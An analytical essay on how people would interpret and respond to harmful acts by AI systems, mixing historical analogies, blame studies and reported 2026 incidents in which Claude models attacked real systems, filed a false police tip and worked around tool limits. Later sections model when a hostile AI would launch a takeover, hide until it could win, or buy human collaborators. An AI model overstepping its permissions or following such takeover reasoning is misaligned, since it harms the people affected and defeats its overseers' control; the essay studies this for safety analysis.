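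Two days after Germany occupied Prague, Chamberlain reasoned in a way close to correspondent inference. He could explain Hitler's earlier gains as attempts to bring Germans into one state, but most people in Prague were Czech. Because that aim could not account for the occupation's effect, he began to doubt that Hitler's aims were limited and asked whether Germany was now attempting "to dominate the world by force".

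German power had also grown. Germany captured the Czech army's weapons and the Škoda arms works, and the British government heard rumours that Romania, with its oil, might be next. But the balance of power had given Britain a better reason to fight in 1938, when Czechoslovakia still had a large army behind fortified borders. Britain made its promise after losing that potential ally, and its military chiefs knew they could do little to defend Poland directly. British beliefs about Germany's aims therefore seem to have mattered more than German power, although Britain's rearmament had made a firmer policy less dangerous.

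Britain changed its policy sixteen days after Germany occupied Prague, but three years after Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, its first major breach of the European settlement. No British citizens had died in a German attack, and the Czechs had barely resisted. Germany's broken promise to Britain changed Chamberlain's mind more than the amount of violence did. Even then, he promised to defend Poland's independence but not its exact borders, which left room to negotiate over the German-speaking city of Danzig.

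Germany's other potential victims were much slower to unite. Poland had taken a piece of Czechoslovakia after Munich, and in 1939 it refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory to fight Germany. Britain and France negotiated with the Soviet Union that summer without success. In August, Stalin made a pact with Hitler that divided eastern Europe between them. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, by which time Germany had conquered most of the continent.

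### The war against Islamic State

Islamic State was open about its extreme aims. Its predecessor had proclaimed an Islamic state in Iraq in 2006, and the group rejected the region's borders and regarded Shia Muslims as apostates. Yet foreign governments did little about it for years. In January 2014, after its fighters had entered the Iraqi city of Fallujah, President Barack Obama compared such groups to a school reserve team wearing professional uniforms.

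The group captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, on June 10, 2014. Iran sent advisers and weapons to Iraq within days, and the country's leading Shia cleric called for volunteers. The United States did not begin air strikes until August 8, when the group was approaching the Kurdish capital, Erbil, and had begun massacring Yazidis, a religious minority. Obama later said he had held back partly to keep pressure on Iraq's prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, to form a more inclusive government or make way for someone who would. In September, several Arab monarchies joined American strikes in Syria.

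The timing suggests that the group's power mattered more than its aims, since the aims had hardly changed. It was still weak compared with its enemies, with between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters that September according to American intelligence, but it could now threaten cities and governments that others cared about. Its openly extreme aims probably help explain why so many rivals wanted it defeated, including the United States, Iran, Iraqi Shia militias, Kurdish forces and even al-Qaida's branch in Syria.

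These groups fought the same enemy but remained rivals. When Mosul fell, Kurdish forces used the Iraqi army's collapse to occupy the disputed oil city of Kirkuk. In March 2015, the United States refused to bomb Tikrit for the Iraqi government until Iranian-backed militias pulled back. Turkey began its own air campaign only in July 2015, after a suicide bombing killed more than 30 people in the Turkish town of Suruç, and then aimed most of its strikes at the Kurdish PKK. Three months after Iraq retook Mosul in 2017, its army drove the Kurds out of Kirkuk.

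Thousands of Iraqis and Syrians had died by the time the coalition against the Islamic State formed. Even then, some of the group's enemies bargained with it over particular things they wanted, despite its maximalist aim. In September 2014, Turkey secured the release of 49 hostages taken from its Mosul consulate, reportedly in exchange for prisoners. According to the US Treasury, middlemen bought the group's oil for the Syrian government, which the group was trying to overthrow.

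### A shared threat without an enemy

COVID-19 threatened every country, but there was no attacker whose aims anyone could judge. Many people still rallied behind their governments in the first months of 2020, which is further evidence that people can rally without believing they face an enemy.

Cooperation between governments was uneven. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies in several countries had vaccines ready within a year. European Union governments agreed in July 2020 to jointly borrow €750 billion for their recovery. But in March, Germany and France had restricted exports of protective equipment while Italy was asking for them. The UN secretary-general called for a worldwide ceasefire that month, but the Security Council did not endorse one until July, largely because the United States and China disagreed about mentioning the World Health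 Organization.

Shared danger can even intensify competition, as it did over COVID-19 vaccines. Rich countries bought far more doses than they needed, and COVAX, the international scheme for distributing vaccines, delivered fewer than half of the two billion doses it had planned for 2021. Each government had good reason to protect its own voters first, even though the virus would keep spreading elsewhere. No government could make a separate peace with the virus, as Stalin had with Hitler, so these failures came from shortages and the governments' own rivalries.

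## How people read harmful acts by AI systems

People could see a harmful AI system as something without aims, like the coronavirus, or as an agent with aims, like Islamic State, which announced what it wanted. If they think a machine has malfunctioned, they have a problem to fix but no enemy. If they think an agent meant to do harm, they may expect it to do more. Abrahms's argument depends on the second view, because its first step is that people treat an act as intended and infer a goal from it. People could also blame the company behind the system, much as they blame a dog's owner for a bite.

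### Outcomes and intentions

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues asked people to judge the same acts performed by either a person or a machine. They concluded that people judge other people by their intentions and machines by the outcome. If that is right, people would condemn an AI system for the damage without asking what it was trying to achieve, and Abrahms's argument would fail at its first step.

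Other experiments found that people do sometimes ascribe intentions to machines. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes work by de Graaf and Malle, who had people rate how intentional various behaviours seemed. The ratings were similar for robots and humans on some behaviours and different on others. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a robot or a person offered participants a cookie, sometimes with money attached. Participants thought equally well of both when the offer was just a cookie. When money came with it, they rated the robot's intentions better than the person's, by 0.78 standard deviations. They seem to have suspected the robot less than the person of having a hidden motive.

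All this research dates from before 2025, when few people had used an AI system that could carry out long tasks on its own.

### From one system to all of them

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one AI's bad act lowers people's opinion of other AIs. Participants read about a human or AI office assistant. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and this harmed its co-workers. In the other, it installed ordinary software and the day passed normally. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various wrong things, such as breaking the law despite orders not to.

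In the first study, 720 American participants rated chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group. In the second, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 participants rated AIs and humans in general.

| Likelihood of acting immorally (1 to 7) | After an ordinary act | After a harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
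| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One bad AI made people think worse of AIs in general, while one bad human assistant made them think worse of human assistants but not of humanity. The difference between humans and AIs in the second study had a partial eta-squared of 0.04, between a small and a medium effect by the usual conventions. Longoni and colleagues had earlier found something similar for mistakes in running welfare programmes, in 13 experiments with over 3,000 participants.

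"Double standard" is a slightly unfair name for this. Even after reading about the malicious AI, people rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally than humans in general. People already know a lot about humans, so they learn little from one more bad person. Copies of the same AI model also behave alike, so it is sensible to generalise from one copy to the others, though less so from one company's model to another's.

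The experiment shows that people will infer a bad character from an AI's act and extend it to uninvolved systems. It doesn't show that they would infer the intention themselves, because they read in the story that the assistant had acted deliberately. The questions also didn't cover goals, and someone can think that AIs are prone to breaking rules without thinking that they want to destroy anyone's society.

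### Blame for the system, its user and its developer

Newer experiments suggest that people consider more than the outcome when they judge a machine. In the first of five studies in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which the system did by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the system's blame at 78 and the user's at 45, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. About a quarter of their written explanations mentioned intent or foresight, and a fifth mentioned the system's autonomy.

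The second study, with about 160 people, varied who had chosen what:

| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack bank accounts | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both, in order to gain power | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

The victims lost their money in every version, yet the AI received far more blame when it had chosen the crime itself. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge machines only by outcomes. It also shows that people took the situation into account, as they should under correspondent inference theory. They did so only partly, as in the Castro essay experiment, since the AI still received a blame rating of 47 when it was following orders.

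The third row matters most for Abrahms's argument. An AI that stole money because it was seeking power got no more blame than one that stole because someone had asked it for money. If an extreme aim alarms people more than a limited one, the blame ratings don't show it. People may still have trusted the power-seeking system less, or been more willing to shut it down, but Carro and Lagnado didn't ask about either. They also had just over fifty people per version, so they could have missed a difference of several points.

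People still treat machines as less free than humans. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to hack the accounts, participants rated the person's blame at 87. They had rated the AI's blame at only 47 when it carried out the same order.

Another of their studies added a developer that had skipped security tests, or had run them and released the system anyway. Participants thought the developer was a major cause of the theft. Adding the developer made them blame the user less, but hardly changed their view of the AI. People can therefore blame both a company for carelessness and its system for the crime.

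Legal fault works differently, because a larger share for one party means a smaller share for another. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm, including lost data, a bad weight-loss plan and a scam in which a cloned voice faked a kidnapping. Thirty-six percent assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In between 27 and 73 percent of the cases where the AI had been given a share, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of that share went to the victim or the user rather than all of it going to the company deploying the system.

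Nearly two-thirds of these jurors assigned no fault to the AI even when they could, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed it heavily. The jurors had just learned the legal tests for negligence and were judging accidents, while the AI in the bank story had chosen a crime. People seem much more likely to see an AI as an agent, rather than a faulty product, when the story includes a choice.

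### What Claude did in 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that some of them had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), OpenAI, a rival company, had made a similar disclosure.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident and examined all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Another model attacked a real company's website in four runs.

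A model has a good excuse for attacking if it believes it is in an exercise. Anthropic tested this excuse by editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely and still attacked. Anthropic called the behaviour narrow but "misaligned", meaning it departed from what the company wants of its models. The models kept to the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done.

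The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case in August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

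The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) were milder. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

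In the best-known case, on July 18, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips from the public. The model filled in the tip form, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder.

Somebody who saw only the tip and its likely effects might have concluded that the sender wanted to mislead the police, though the instruction behind it was innocuous. Abrahms thinks targets make this kind of mistake. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, 81 days later. They then found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They learned of the act and the company's explanation together, so the case isn't evidence of what people infer from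 damage alone.

### How people explained the incidents

Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. This explanation gives the model a very limited goal, which is to finish the job. The company said it was changing its training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The UK institute stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

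Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, since customers will forgive an overeager product more readily than a hostile one. Most of the evidence about what the models did also comes from Anthropic's records. The British case is a partial exception, because the institute ran the tests itself and published its own report.

The police directed their complaint at the industry. In a statement that mentioned "real victims, grieving families", they demanded that technology companies prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They did not speculate about the model's aims. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, also stressed that months passed before the company informed the police.

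Journalists were less consistent. Landymore's headline described the model as "posing as a person", which suggests an intent to deceive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* stated that the cause of the earlier break-ins "was not a model deciding to break out". A month later, the same outlet published *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026), where the word "rogue" suggests roughly the opposite.

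The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on September 30 that the FTC was investigating both companies. The Philadelphia tip was not yet public, so it can't have started the inquiry. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, then reported that the agency had issued subpoenas.

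The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each ran to more than 50 pages, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to make executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wanted to know whether the companies had misled their customers, which treats the incidents as a matter of corporate conduct. But the FTC can subpoena a company but not a model, so even an official who privately believed that Claude was hostile would have had to use the same procedure. Regulators' actions are therefore weak evidence of what they believe about an AI system's aims.

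### Polls before and after

The most useful comparison is between two Quinnipiac University polls, one taken before the disclosures of July and August and one after. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53 percent in September. The difference is smaller than the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error, so the polls show no clear change.

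Opinion had already become more negative before the incidents, with an 11-point rise in the year to March. People who already expected harm may have learned little from the incidents. The question also concerns daily life, so someone could become much more worried about AI agents attacking computer systems without changing their answer.

The September poll asked more directly about autonomous systems. Even after months of news about "rogue" agents, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Seventy-three percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results come without earlier figures for comparison, so they don't show whether the incidents changed people's views.

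Seventy-four percent of Americans also told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. A public this suspicious of companies will readily believe that one has been careless, so Anthropic's critics did not need to show that its AI was hostile to make their case.

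Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may offer a better comparison. The centre put the same core questions to about 1,300 Americans in February and March and again in June and July, finishing before Anthropic's first disclosure. Those two surveys show how much answers drift without such news, and a third could be compared with them. The October report is harder to assess because both Quinnipiac polls came before it, as did the AP-NORC poll in the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), in which about eight in ten wanted the government to make sure that AI stays under human control.

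### Hostile aims, a malfunction or negligence

People who think a system is hostile have reason to shut it down and to distrust anything it offers. Those who think it malfunctioned will want engineers to find the fault and restrict its access in the meantime. Those who blame the company will want inspections, penalties and compensation.

Most of the responses in 2026 fit the last two explanations. Anthropic and the UK institute changed their tests, and the FTC investigated the companies. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Respondents might well have chosen "stop" because they feared a hostile AI, or only because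 they thought the companies were reckless.

In an AI system, a malfunction and a hostile aim can be the same thing. A fault in training can give the system a goal that nobody wanted, which it then pursues competently. An engineer would call this a defect, though a victim might reasonably call the system an enemy. Both would expect it to act the same way again in similar circumstances, but they would disagree about whether there was anyone to negotiate with.

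Claude made no demands in the 2026 cases, so nobody had to decide whether to concede something or whether to believe a promise to stop. The cases therefore bear only on the first step of Abrahms's argument.

They are also a weak test of that step. The incidents in the October report had "minimal real-world impact", by Anthropic's account, and the false tip ended up as spam. The earlier break-ins were more serious, but they happened during hacking exercises that people had set for the models. None of these acts was an attack meant to hurt people, so the fairly calm reaction is very weak evidence of how people would respond to mass harm.

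Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people blame an AI more when the harm is worse. Manoli and colleagues describe a study by Hong in which 248 people read about accidents involving a self-driving car or a human driver. They blamed the car more than the driver, and greater severity increased the blame. But in a study of 513 people by Stuart and Kneer, participants were less willing to blame an AI when its decision turned out badly than when nothing happened. They suggest that a bad outcome makes people look for a human to hold responsible.

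Researchers could test the inference more directly by repeating Abrahms's hostage experiment with an AI system in place of the armed group. Participants would say what they thought it wanted, and whether they held the system, its developer or both responsible.

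## Whether an open attack by an AI would unite people against it

If an AI system openly tried to take control from humanity, almost everyone would have a reason to want it stopped. In a civil war, many people stand to gain from either side's victory, but hardly anyone could expect to gain from an AI takeover, apart from the few who would welcome the end of humanity. Even rival governments would share an interest in preventing it. An open attempt would also settle the argument over whether AI systems could ever attack people, which is hard to settle while the danger is hypothetical.

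### Impatient attackers

The hope that an open attack would unite people is strongest if the first attack fails. An AI system planning a takeover would have to judge when it was ready, which is very hard. If many systems were planning one, the most overconfident would attack first.

Suppose a successful attack takes 12 years of preparation, and AI systems independently estimate this time with no average error and a standard deviation of 3 years. A single system would wait 12 years on average. With ten systems, the lowest estimate averages about 7.4 years, and with a hundred, about 4.5. The first of a hundred systems to attack would therefore be badly unprepared, and its failure would put people on guard against the other 99. Some of those might also attack early because they would expect people to start looking for them.

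This arithmetic assumes the estimates are independent. A hundred copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake, so they would count as one system. A cautious system could also allow for its own errors and wait until it was nearly certain of winning. Later systems may also need less time. For example, a system built in 2030 that wrongly thinks it needs seven years would attack in 2037. A system built in 2034 that really needs only two years would win in 2036, before the first system's attack had alerted anybody.

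### Patient attackers

A capable system might therefore wait to attack until it could win. Rebels mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks on their government, and civil wars often break out quickly once many people see a chance to succeed together. Hostile AI systems could likewise behave well for years while companies ran more copies of them and gave them more important work. People might notice some warning signs without knowing which mattered.

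Waiting is also risky for the AI. Its developer might retain control by retraining it, replacing it or discovering its goals, and a rival system with different goals might act first. A system that expects no better chance later may attack now even if it is unlikely to succeed. So some early attacks seem likely if hostile systems are common and varied, and much less likely if they are few or nearly identical.

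The attacks that people saw would then be a misleading sample, because they would come mostly from systems that were careless, desperate or after something small. People who had easily beaten three such systems might conclude that they could beat any AI. If each failed attack were stronger than the last, the threat would be harder to dismiss, but the second or third attack might succeed.

### How much time an attack leaves

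Unity helps people only if they have time to act on it. Britain took sixteen days to change its policy after Germany occupied Prague, and the United States took about two months to start bombing Islamic State after the fall of Mosul. Both governments knew who the enemy was and had working armed forces. If an AI system could disable governments within a few days, no coalition would form in time, however united people felt. If its attack stalled after doing some damage, people might have months to organize a response.

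After some attacks, people would have time to act against the AI but little attention to spare for it. For example, a government struggling with a severe pandemic might do nothing about the AI system that had helped to cause it, while companies went on building stronger ones.

A slow attack might never produce a moment when people realised it was happening. Alarm also depends more on the disruption people experience than on how serious the breach is. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and the resulting queues and panic buying became national news. A 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's electricity grid was technically more sophisticated and cut off about 230,000 customers, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security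 profession remember it.

### Drawing the wrong lesson

A visible attack by an AI system that fails could serve as a warning shot, a harmful act that falls short of catastrophe and could prompt people to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that this would work. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it. Any warning would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might respond to that system's faults.

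Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could say the real danger was the terrorist, and that they must hurry to build better AI for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Both replies would be partly true, and both would speed up the development that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

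Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Researchers still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have persuaded governments to ban the riskiest experiments, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research continued "largely unfettered" around the world.

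They contrast this with the fire that killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, worked out the probable causes and built a safer one. AI developers can't trace a model's bad behaviour to a faulty part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Even if the public united behind solving the problem, people might not know what to fix.

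Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a small disaster could lead to drastic action. After September 11, officials who already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein used the attacks to justify invading Iraq, though Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. On this view, the response depends less on the attack than on the plans people already have.

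The Chernobyl disaster is a more encouraging precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments on both sides of the Cold War had adopted a treaty requiring states to notify one another of such accidents. They already had an international agency that could draft it. The treaty was narrow, however, and left every country free to keep building reactors.

People disagreed about COVID's origin, whereas an AI system that announced its aims and attacked in the open would leave less doubt about who was responsible. But many attacks would be more ambiguous. If power stations failed across the United States during a crisis over Taiwan, most Americans would suspect China. The Chinese government might reply that one of its AI systems had acted alone, but a guilty government would say the same thing. An attack by an AI could then unite each country against the other,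 even if the AI hadn't planned it.

### Robots and human solidarity

Psychologists have tested a much milder version of the idea that machines could bring people together. In *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020) compare robot workers to the aliens in the film *Independence Day*, whose attack unites the people of Earth. They reason that the gap between Christians and Muslims looks smaller beside the gap between humans and machines.

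The same team ran six studies with over 3,000 participants in total. In one of them, reported in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), Jackson, Castelo and Gray asked 599 people how they would feel about having an immigrant, or someone of a different race, religion or sexual orientation, as their doctor, manager or child's spouse. Participants who also rated a humanoid robot for each role rated the humans about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who didn't. This may have little to do with solidarity, since almost anyone seems more acceptable in these roles when compared with a robot.

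In another study, which is harder to dismiss, participants acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among its workers. When all the workers were human, Black workers received $4.67 less than White workers on average. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29. The gap between Asian and White workers also shrank, but the change was not statistically significant.

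In a fifth study, people who wrote about the growing robot workforce placed one more of twelve social groups in the same category as themselves than people who wrote about breakfast or a time they had felt anxious. But they were no less prejudiced overall. Across all six studies, thinking about robots reduced prejudice by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. However, in data that Jackson and colleagues collected from 37 countries, prejudice had grown more in the countries that had automated fastest, partly because unemployment had risen there.

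Later research has also found the opposite effect. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports eight studies in which people who felt threatened by robots were less inclined to help others, especially people outside their own group. One of the studies used a 2012 survey of 26,751 Europeans, in which those who saw robots as more of a threat were less supportive of humanitarian aid. The correlation was weak (−0.15), and a survey can't show that fear of robots reduced support for aid. The eight studies were not a replication of the earlier research, because they measured helpfulness rather than prejudice.

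Xu and colleagues' explanation matters more here than the size of the effect. They found that the threat made people more anxious about humanity's future, and that more anxious people were less willing to help. They argue that a shared danger brings people together when resources seem sufficient to deal with it and everyone suffers equally. Robots affect people unequally, taking some people's jobs while making others rich. An AI attack that crippled one country's hospitals and spared its neighbour's would also be unequal.

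Competition for work may also explain the tension between native-born workers and immigrants that the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* links to automation. Jackson and colleagues suggest that robots reduce prejudice when people see them as a separate group, such as humanoid robots in a factory, and increase it when people see only an economic change, such as self-checkout tills. But LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* reports that people are more likely to mistreat other people after dealing with AI that seems more human.

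People would more easily see an attacking AI as a separate group than they would a checkout till, which favours the hopeful view. However, none of these studies involved an attack, and people can tolerate a group without cooperating with it. For example, someone can be happy to have an immigrant as a doctor and still refuse to share military secrets with the doctor's home country.

### Why people facing a common threat stay divided

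Park and Tegmark model a conflict between two movements. One wants to restrict AI to uses that help people in their work, and the other wants companies to be free to replace workers with AI. The opponent in this model is a group of people and companies, and the battles include lawsuits, strikes and votes. Much of the logic also applies to a hostile AI.

The first movement has m parts and the second has n. Each divides its strength evenly among its parts. They fight one battle at a time along a row of battlefields, and the winner of each battle advances one step, until one side has lost all its ground. A movement with more parts can lose more battles before it is finished, but each part is weaker. If the second movement has s times the total strength of the first, the first wins any one battle with probability 1/(1 + sm/n). Writing k for sm/n, it wins the whole conflict with probability

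q = (1 − k^m) / (1 − k^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) when k is exactly 1. The formula gives these chances of victory for the first movement:

| Parts in the first movement | Equal opponent in ten parts | Opponent four times as strong, in ten parts | Opponent four times as strong, united |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 96% | 39% | 12% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.1% | 5% |

Some division slightly helps a side facing an equally strong opponent that is itself divided, but it greatly reduces its chances against a much stronger one. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best once the opponent is strong enough. The last column adapts the model to a single AI system, or many copies acting together, by setting n to 1. In that case, people are four times as likely to win if they unite as if they split into five groups, but even united they lose four times out of five.

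The members in the model then decide whether to unite. Uniting requires a sacrifice from each member, and any member can veto it. A member agrees only if the value it puts on victory, multiplied by the increase in the chance of victory, exceeds its sacrifice. In the middle column, joining two parts into one raises the chance of victory from 39 to 60 percent, so a member agrees if it values victory at more than about 4.7 times its sacrifice.

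Park and Tegmark identify five reasons to refuse. A member may care little about the future, underestimate the harm of losing, expect to benefit from the other side's victory, think defeat is certain, or think victory is certain.

An open attack would help by showing people who had thought AI was harmless, or easy to defeat, that they were wrong. But it could also persuade people that resistance is hopeless. Someone who thinks the AI is twenty times as strong as its divided opponents, rather than four times, would expect unity to raise the chance of victory from almost nothing to only about 1 in 2,000, and would see little reason to make the sacrifices it requires. A very frightening attack might therefore produce less cooperation than a moderately frightening one.

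The veto rule makes unity harder in the model than it usually is in practice, since the United States and its partners didn't wait for Turkey before bombing Islamic State. But the rule also removes an obstacle to unity, because no member can benefit without contributing, whereas real governments often leave the work to others.

### People who depend on the AI or take its side

The more people relied on AI, the more they would lose by uniting against it. Park and Tegmark describe a race between companies that want people to become dependent on their products and a public that may be slow to organise against them. Once hospitals, banks and armies run on AI systems, switching those systems off does serious harm. People could keep using systems that had taken no part in the attack, and might need them to organise a defence, but they would have to decide which ones to trust. People whose livelihoods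 depended on the systems would probably decide differently from those who had rarely used them.

A few people would welcome the AI's victory. Park and Tegmark quote Rich Sutton, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who said in a talk that AI systems would displace humans and that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute." Someone who accepts a peaceful succession can still be appalled by an attack. Others might think the system had rights and that its owners had mistreated it.

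People would probably be more likely to help an attacking AI out of fear or for money than out of philosophical conviction. An AI that seemed likely to win could threaten people, pay them or promise to treat them well afterwards. It wouldn't need many helpers if they held important positions. But each open act of violence would make its promises harder to believe, including those it made to collaborators.

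### Rival governments

Governments have already agreed, in general terms, that AI could be very dangerous. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the next big summit, in Paris.

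Official Chinese warnings about AI have since grown stronger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it makes it easier for Chinese officials to raise the danger with foreigners.

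Meanwhile the United States and China are competing hard. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended the practice in talks that July, so the two governments at least talk about AI. But fear of losing control of AI wouldn't necessarily make them cooperate, since each may think the other is more reckless and want to stay ahead for that reason.

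A simple example suggests how an attack could change their incentives. Two states each decide whether to restrict their own AI systems. Each would lose 100 in an AI takeover. A state loses 10 by restricting its systems, and if it restricts alone, it loses another 15 and its rival gains 15. After an attack, both states put the risk of a takeover at 5 percent if both restrict, 40 percent if only one does and 50 percent if neither does. Before the attack, they thought each of these risks was a tenth as large. The table gives one state's expected loss.

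| | Before the attack: restrict | Before the attack: don't | After the attack: restrict | After the attack: don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival restricts | 10.5 | −11 | 15 | 25 |
| Rival doesn't | 29 | 5 | 65 | 50 |

Before the attack, each state does better by not restricting, whatever its rival does. Afterwards, each prefers to restrict if the other will, but restricting alone is still the worst outcome. Both now have a reason to cooperate, but the attack gives neither a reason to believe the other's promise. A smaller attack might not raise the risks enough to change either state's preferences.

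The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both of them. Within a year they set up a direct communications link and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect most such tests from a distance without relying on the other's word. They couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those out of the treaty, and both kept testing underground for decades. Governments that wanted to restrict AI together after an attack would likewise find it easier to agree about large data centres, which are hard to hide, than about what the computers inside them are doing.

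## Whether bargaining with an AI could survive an attack

After an attack, governments would also have to decide whether to bargain with the AI system. Goldstein considers AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans, have goals that conflict with ours, and plan around what we are likely to do. His reasons for expecting war would apply even if each side knew exactly what the other wanted.

### Why a deal should beat a war

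Suppose humans and AI systems have to divide computers, energy and land worth 100 in total. A war would destroy 20 and leave the remaining 80 to the winner. If each side is equally likely to win, each expects 40 from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40, and such splits exist because peace saves the 20 that war would destroy.

The AI and humans can fail to reach a deal in this range if they disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chances of winning at 70 percent, it expects 56 from war. If humans put their own chances at 65 percent, they expect 52. Those expectations add up to 108, so no division of 100 can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

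Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI. Nobody can work out an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. The two sides may also weigh the same evidence differently. People who can only imagine an AI as a docile servant will be almost certain they would win. Both sides also have reasons to bluff, and bluffing works better when nobody can measure how strong each side is.

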